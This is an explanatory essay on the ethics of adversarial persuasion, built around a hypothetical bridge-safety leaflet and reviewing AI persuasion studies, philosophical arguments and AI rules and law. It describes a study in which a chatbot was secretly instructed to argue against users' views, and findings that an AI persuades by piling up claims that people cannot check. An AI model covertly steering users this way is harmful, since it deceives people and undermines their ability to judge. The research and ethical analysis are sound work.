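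These results can be read as good news, since people seem to respond to information. When the researchers slowed the AI down, participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

Participants could barely tell which information was true. Whether they thought a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate, and they felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Across the human and AI conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

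They also had little time to check the AI's claims. At full speed, the AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. If each claim takes two minutes to check, checking them all would take 74 minutes.

The researchers suggest three ways a large number of claims might persuade people. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters most to a particular person. In both cases people are responding to reasons, though some of the reasons may be false. Or people might treat the number of claims as a sign of a strong case without considering each one.

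Judging a conclusion by the number of arguments for it makes some sense with human persuaders, who have to work to find each one. If someone finds ten good arguments in an afternoon, their side probably has a lot going for it. An AI can list dozens of points for almost any conclusion in seconds, so the number of points it lists is very little evidence for the conclusion.

The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right. When they questioned participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI had kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans had. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner, so this is slight evidence against the idea that the AI had merely overwhelmed people.

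Readers can spend longer on a leaflet than on a chat reply, but few residents will spend an hour checking its claims. A writer who wants them to examine the reasons should choose the few that matter most and say where to check them. A leaflet with thirty-seven accurate claims about girders could convince more people but make it harder to see which claims the conclusion depends on.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

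In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to read or discuss a persuasive text. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

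| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, partly because the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw the subject come up, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss economics. Even among users who did encounter the chatbot's argument, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only about 0.07 standard deviations. The passages naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt version.

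The comparison doesn't show that openness makes persuasion work better, because the overt conversation was also longer and entirely about basic income. The researchers also measured its effect immediately, whereas the effects of the covert arguments often had days or weeks to fade. Among users who'd had a chance to discuss basic income within the previous day, the covert effect was 0.099.

Users of the covert chatbot still rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that raised the subject more often or argued harder might persuade more people, but it would also be easier to catch.

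A determined company might achieve a larger effect, because the researchers told their chatbot to be subtle and changed only its instructions, without training it to persuade. On the other hand, they chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and paid participants to use the chatbot. Even an effect this small could matter in a close election.

The tester's scores are probably inflated in the same way, because they come from residents who agreed to read a leaflet. If only one household in ten reads what comes through the door, D's 12 points become an average of 1.2 across the town, and B's 7 points become 0.7. Printing D, the false leaflet, instead of B would then gain the tester half a point, and everyone who read and believed it would still be deceived.

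## Why adversarial persuasion is wrong, and when it may be excused

Residents who believe leaflet D are wrong about the next valley, but they also stay off an unsafe bridge. If the tester was still wrong to print it, the usual explanations are harm to readers, loss of autonomy, disrespect and damage to trust. Philosophers have mostly considered these in discussing manipulation and deception, but they are relevant to adversarial persuasion in general.

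### Harm

People act on their beliefs, so someone with a false belief about a danger may well end up worse off. If the bridge were sound, for example, everyone who believed D would take a long detour for nothing. Other things being equal, it is wrong to make people worse off in this way.

But the same kind of influence can leave people better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Irving manipulates her into staying away. He may have been right to do so, but it would have been better to help her some other way. That is true even though Tonya came to no harm, so harm cannot be the only thing wrong with manipulation.

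Someone who thinks harm explains everything could reply that risk matters too. A driver who speeds through a red light does something wrong even if the road is empty. The tester would have printed D whether or not the bridge was sound, so only luck kept residents from being harmed. This is a good objection to what the tester did, but it works less well against an investigator who has read the engineers' report, knows the bridge is unsafe, and prints D to save lives.

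### Autonomy

The argument from autonomy has three premises:

1. People are entitled to decide for themselves what to believe and do about matters such as crossing a bridge.
2. Deciding for yourself requires that nobody distort the considerations you are deciding on.
3. Adversarial persuaders distort those considerations whenever it helps them.

The philosopher Sarah Buss rejects this argument. In 2005 she pointed out that manipulators usually rely on their victims to make a choice. A resident who reads D still weighs what she has read and decides for herself whether to cross. Buss also denies that autonomous people would refuse to let anyone manipulate or deceive them. Such behaviour is everywhere and often benign, and people falling in love do a good deal of it. She concludes that our duty to avoid manipulation and deception has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy".

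One answer is that false information leaves people free to choose but makes them less able to get what they want. If a resident wants the shortest safe route to work and D scares her off a safe bridge, she freely chooses a longer route than she needs. But if the bridge is unsafe, D helps her get what she wants, so this answer doesn't show that D reduces her autonomy.

Breakey distinguishes the ability to run your own life from what he calls epistemic autonomy, the ability to think things through for yourself. D could interfere with a resident's epistemic autonomy even if it made their life go better. Breakey also quotes B. J. Diggs, who observed in 1964 that a persuader, unlike someone who only offers advice, has already decided what the other person should believe. Diggs thought that persuaders therefore had a greater responsibility. The investigator has this responsibility too, but at least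 gives residents accurate material they can use to disagree.

### Disrespect

According to Buss, when manipulation is wrong, this is because the manipulator treats his victim as "a character in his plot" instead of as someone who shares the world with him (quoted in Mitchell and Douglas 2024, *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*). People who reason together are equals, and each can affect what the other thinks. The tester studies how residents respond to leaflets, but nothing they could say about the bridge would change the tester's mind.

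Massimo Renzo adds that manipulators make people's reasoning serve somebody else's ends. If a resident trusts D, the better she reasons from it, the more reliably she reaches the conclusion the tester wanted. Renzo thinks this is objectionable even when the manipulator means well, because the manipulator is still imposing an end on her instead of leaving her to pursue her own. Unlike the argument from harm, this argument also applies to the investigator who prints D to save lives.

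A strict version of the argument would forbid too much. If respect meant addressing people only as unemotional reasoners, nobody could appeal to a reader's fear or pity, even when those feelings were appropriate. The nurse's poster of the falling bus would be disrespectful no matter how great the danger.

Sophie Gibert raised a more basic doubt in 2023. She argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right, perhaps a right not to be lied to, and not because it is manipulation. This fits the two leaflets. Leaflet D is wrong because it contains lies, while the tester's leaflet B is accurate and seems to infringe no right, however many drafts it outperformed. But Gibert has to show that every clearly wrongful case infringes a right we already had reason to believe in. Anna's silence about fetal development is a difficult case for Gibert's view, because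 Bob has no obvious right to hear everything Anna knows.

### Shared trust

Adversarial persuasion can also affect people who never read the leaflet. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (first posted in 2013), Scott Alexander recalls reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky when he was young and finding him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and each seemed obviously correct too. He finally broke out of this cycle by reading other cranks, whose theories seemed just as well supported but contradicted each other. For example, one traced the story of Noah's Flood to the sinking of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit.

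Alexander concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history, so he now believes the archaeology professors. If someone offers him a brilliant argument against them, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind. Psychologists call giving up after repeated failure "learned helplessness", but he thinks it is the right response here. He still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects. He thinks less educated people do well to be more cautious, since any smooth talker could otherwise argue them into anything.

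Part of the harm falls on honest writers. Suppose that 80 of every 100 leaflets a resident finds convincing are right, and she can't tell which. She should be 80% confident in the next one. If testers then add 60 convincing falsehoods, only 80 of 160 are right, and her confidence should fall to 50%. The honest writers have done nothing differently, but she now has less reason to believe them. She is harmed too, because she will ignore some true warnings. Alexander admits that people who never learn to distrust convincing arguments in this way are the only ones who can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

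According to the argument from trust, readers have to rely on writers they can't check, and each convincing falsehood makes this reliance less reasonable. When readers respond by discounting everything, both they and honest writers suffer. The tester can reply that one leaflet barely affects how much people trust leaflets, and doesn't affect it at all if nobody finds out that it was false.

An undiscovered lie still does damage, though, because residents go on trusting leaflets more than they should, which exposes them to the next lie. A single advertisement may make no difference to a whole country, but residents of a small town might read three leaflets about the bridge in a year. If one turns out to describe a collapse that never happened, many will doubt the other two and may even doubt the engineers.

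Something similar may have happened in public health during the COVID-19 pandemic. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, observes that people cited scientists' and officials' perceived lack of openness as support for the story that politics was driving their advice. He thinks such suspicion can spread even when the story is wrong.

### Always wrong, or usually?

These arguments don't establish how serious the wrong is. Almost nobody thinks manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. If an interrogator could manipulate a captured terrorist into revealing where she had hidden a bomb, most people would want him to.

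A more moderate view is that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, meaning there is always a reason against it, though other reasons may outweigh that one. If the interrogator could find the bomb just as quickly by honest means, he should use them. Others think manipulation is only presumptively wrong, meaning it is wrong unless something about the situation cancels the wrong entirely. On that view, the interrogator may have no reason to prefer honest means. Marcia Baron combines the two views, holding that some situations cancel the wrong and that manipulation is pro tanto wrong in all others. The table applies these views to adversarial persuasion.

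| View | Printing D to keep the school bus off an unsafe bridge | Bluffing in a card game |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Always pro tanto wrong | Perhaps justified, but an honest way would be better | Perhaps justified, but there is something against it |
| Presumptively wrong | Perhaps not wrong in any respect | Not wrong in any respect |
| Baron's combination | Perhaps justified, but an honest way would be better | Not wrong in any respect |

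Baron's answers seem the most sensible. Card players don't need to apologise for bluffing, but someone who invents an accident for a good cause does.

In *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, Marshall distinguishes excuses that remove the wrong from excuses that only outweigh it. If you fully understand what I might do and rationally agree to let me persuade you by any means, I might not be disrespecting you even if I use underhand tricks. If I instead lie to you to prevent a disaster, I may be justified, but you could still reasonably resent the lie, and I may owe you an apology.

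Cohen goes further, holding that manipulation is "not even typically bad" and seems bad only because people think of extreme examples. For him, manipulation includes soothing a nervous guest by non-rational means so that a conversation goes smoothly, and he thinks social life depends on such acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that people normally use the word "manipulation" to criticise, so a definition this broad misses part of what they mean.

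Even if Cohen is right, his examples do little to excuse D. Residents deciding whether to cross a bridge need accurate beliefs about bridges, while the nervous guest doesn't need an accurate belief about how the party is going, at least not urgently. A writer can therefore accept that manipulation is often harmless and still presume that adversarial persuasion about matters of fact is wrong.

### "It's true, and it matters"

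The most famous defence of lying for a good cause is in Plato's *Republic*. Socrates proposes to tell the citizens of an ideal city that they all grew in the earth, and that a god mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers, and iron and bronze into the farmers and craftsmen (414b–415c). He hopes the story will make them care more for the city and each other. Translators often call it the noble lie.

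In 1991 the philosopher Alvin Goldman defended a milder practice, which he called epistemic paternalism. In such cases, people who control information use their own judgement about what an audience should hear, so that the audience ends up with better beliefs. Courts, for example, restrict what jurors may hear about a defendant's past misconduct. Jackson, in *What's Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?*, finds it hard to say what makes this different from ordinary paternalism.

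The courtroom rule gives D little support. Breakey points out that jurors know about such restrictions, so they can allow for them. The rule also comes from the court, not from one of the parties, and it withholds information rather than adding a falsehood, as D does. Residents who believe D get a more accurate view of their own bridge but a less accurate view of the bridge in the next valley.

Stephen John comes closer to defending D. According to McKenna, John thinks scientists should communicate only claims that are well established in their field, but needn't always be fully honest in how they do so. If a politician would dismiss a properly qualified forecast about melting ice sheets as too complicated, a scientist may be justified in giving a single figure that is more precise than the evidence allows. McKenna grants that this might be right about climate change, where so much is at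 stake, but doubts that it applies to science in general. John himself thinks that people who reject science typically suspect scientists of saying whatever serves their own interests. If so, scientists who shade the truth would confirm that suspicion when they need to overcome it.

A writer who uses the excuse "It's true, and it matters" also has to know that the conclusion is true. The investigator knows because the engineers measured the girders. The tester has only the scores, which would look the same if the bridge were sound, so the tester can't use this excuse without first doing what the investigator did.

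A writer who starts with good evidence may still lose track of it. When the investigator gives residents the engineers' actual reasons, someone like the retired steelworker can reply that the engineers measured the wrong girder. Residents can't correct the investigator this way by discussing a collapse that never happened. If most of the town agrees after reading D, that may well feel like confirmation, but it is no evidence about the bridge. Socrates says he would like even the rulers to believe the noble lie, but then nobody would be left who could notice if it stopped doing any good.

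The excuse also requires that honesty wouldn't have worked. In the tester's trial, D moved readers by 12 points and the accurate leaflet B by 7, so D's false claims account for at most the other 5. A danger serious enough to justify lying to a whole town usually also justifies more direct action. The investigator could telephone the bus company or ask the council to put up a barrier.

There might still be an emergency in which nothing else would work. By Marshall's reasoning, the emergency would outweigh the wrong without removing it. Once the bus was using another road, the investigator should tell residents that the collapse was made up and apologise.

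### "The other side does it too"

Suppose the café owners have printed a leaflet falsely claiming that the engineers took bribes. The investigator now seems to face an unfair choice between lying and losing. The difficulty is real, because experiments suggest that invented evidence can persuade people as well as genuine evidence.

The excuse resembles self-defence, but self-defence allows you to hit your attacker, not bystanders. D would deceive the residents, whom the café owners have already lied to, and it wouldn't correct that earlier lie. A resident who believed both leaflets would think that the engineers were corrupt and that a bridge in the next valley had collapsed.

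The excuse works better for one-sidedness, because a one-sided but accurate reply at least gives residents the evidence the café owners left out. But some residents will read only the reply, so it should say that it is one-sided.

The fact that some influence is unavoidable is also not enough of an excuse. Every headline has to be some colour, but that alone doesn't justify a tester in picking the colour that works best. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers a similar argument with the example of a man travelling to a job interview on a packed underground train. He can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. The tester needs a better excuse, such as that the colour makes a true warning easier to notice.

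### "They agreed to it"

People sometimes agree to be misled, as the audience at a magic show does. Misleading them is not wrong if they understand what they are agreeing to, but someone who picks up a leaflet has agreed only to read it. Breakey thinks we should influence people in ways they have accepted or would accept. Writers who hide their methods because readers would object know that they don't have consent.

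A notice saying "This leaflet may use persuasive techniques" wouldn't be enough. To give informed consent to D, a resident would have to know that the writer might invent accidents, and once she knew that, she would stop believing the leaflet. She also can't consent for anyone else. If she tells her neighbour about the collapse, he will assume she is telling him in good faith, as a friend.

### "It's my job"

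Lawyers and competitive debaters both argue for conclusions that somebody else chose, but debaters are easier to defend. Marshall notes that a person can offer reasons in a debate without trying to change anyone's mind very much. The judges assess skill, and the debaters may swap sides in the next round.

Diggs thought that some roles, such as a politician's or a salesman's, carry a duty to persuade. Ordinary moral rules still apply, so people in these roles shouldn't lie. Lawyers also want the jury to believe them, but they face an opposing lawyer, a judge who can stop improper arguments, and a jury that has agreed to hear both sides. A lawyer's role excuses one-sided argument largely because other people are there to supply what the lawyer leaves out.

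The hired writer may say that he is only doing for the construction company what a lawyer does for a client. He has a point if his leaflet names the company that paid for it and the café owners have hired someone equally good, but not if the leaflet looks like a public safety notice. Breakey warns that persuaders may think their role is obvious when it isn't, and a resident who has good reason to expect an impartial account can still have a legitimate complaint. The comparison with a lawyer doesn't excuse false claims, since a lawyer may not knowingly lie to the court.

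### When giving reasons is disrespectful

Adversarial persuasion may be wrong partly because it is disrespectful. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving only good reasons doesn't always avoid this problem. Offering someone reasons can be paternalistic if you do it because you distrust their ability to decide well, if it conveys that distrust, and if the decision belongs to them.

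Tsai describes a father, Peter, who bombards his daughter Claire with arguments for going to law school instead of studying philosophy. The arguments may be good, and it may be rational for Claire to accept them. But because he presses them on her while she is still deciding, she can't consider her options as freely as she could alone. McKenna gives a similar case, in which a doctor urges a chronically ill patient to use a particular device. The doctor controls which treatments the patient can get, and since he doesn't have the illness himself, he can say little about how inconvenient the device would be to live with.

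Timing and relationship matter as well. Mitchell and Douglas imagine a woman who has just learned she is pregnant and isn't sure whether to have an abortion. A mere acquaintance hears about it and immediately offers her excellent arguments for one option. A close friend might have been entitled to do this, especially after giving her time to think. Mitchell and Douglas consider it even more disrespectful to argue with her after she has decided, because this implies that she has chosen badly.

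*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* accepts Tsai's conclusion but not his explanation, and argues that the wrong lies in going against the other person's will. If that is right, Peter could have avoided wronging Claire by asking whether she wanted his opinion. Bondy (2024) replies to Tsai that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is because it interferes with people's inquiries in order to improve their beliefs.

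Marshall thinks political persuasion carries a similar risk even between equals. He argues that many people hold on to political beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as keeping their friends, while taking pride in having reasoned their way to them. Suppose a resident defends the bridge mainly because everyone he drinks with does. An investigator who talks only about girders ignores why he holds the belief, which is insensitive. Telling him that he believes it only to fit in is insulting. Getting one of his friends to hand him the leaflet, so that agreeing feels safe, comes close to manipulating him.

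Marshall relies on psychological research that he admits is open to doubt, and he doesn't conclude that people should stop persuading each other. Choosing not to persuade someone can also be disrespectful. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, treats trying to persuade people as an essential way of recognising that they can reason. If the investigator decided the residents were too stubborn to be worth writing to, the residents would have at least as much reason as Claire to feel insulted.

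Tsai's objection mostly doesn't apply to the investigator's leaflet. Residents can put it down, and the investigator has no power over them. The decision also isn't entirely their own business, since their views affect whether the council closes the bridge to the school bus. The objection would apply more strongly if the investigator visited one elderly driver every evening with another good argument about rust.

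Selecting good reasons for each audience can also be disrespectful. Mitchell and Douglas discuss Claudia Mills's example of a politician who talks about jobs in a conservative working-class district without mentioning that he supports gay rights. He then talks about gay rights to a gay and lesbian group without mentioning that he plans to cut AIDS research. Mills thought this acceptable because nobody can cover everything in one speech. Mitchell and Douglas object that he leaves out whatever would lose him votes, rather than choosing what each audience cares about most. The internet makes it much easier to do this to large numbers of people.

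### Written rules

Some organisations have tried to write rules that separate acceptable from unacceptable influence, mostly for AI systems. *Claude's Constitution*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, describes how the company's Claude models should behave. Anthropic writes that "we don't want Claude to manipulate humans in ethically and epistemically problematic ways", and leaves Claude to work out which ways those are. As a rough guide, it is "a red flag for manipulation" if Claude wouldn't feel comfortable telling someone how it was trying to influence them, or expects that they would be upset to find out. This version of the disclosure test is a warning sign, so it doesn't have to be right in every case.

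In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI says it will not allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. It also asks the models to avoid "steering users with an agenda" in conversation. A model that followed this wouldn't start a campaign about the bridge by itself, but it's unclear from the wording whether it may help a resident write a one-sided leaflet.

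The law is narrower. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" only under further conditions. The techniques must have the purpose or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. If the tester used an AI system to write D and residents took a slightly longer route to work, the ban probably wouldn't apply. It wouldn't apply if the tester wrote D by hand, because it covers only AI systems.

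In 2025 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a legal right against some forms of manipulation. He would apply it to AI, deepfakes and "sludge", meaning obstacles that companies or officials create deliberately, such as a needlessly long form for cancelling a subscription. Sunstein doubts that a precise definition could capture everything people call manipulation, but he thinks an approximate one is good enough for the law if it identifies the kinds governments should regulate.
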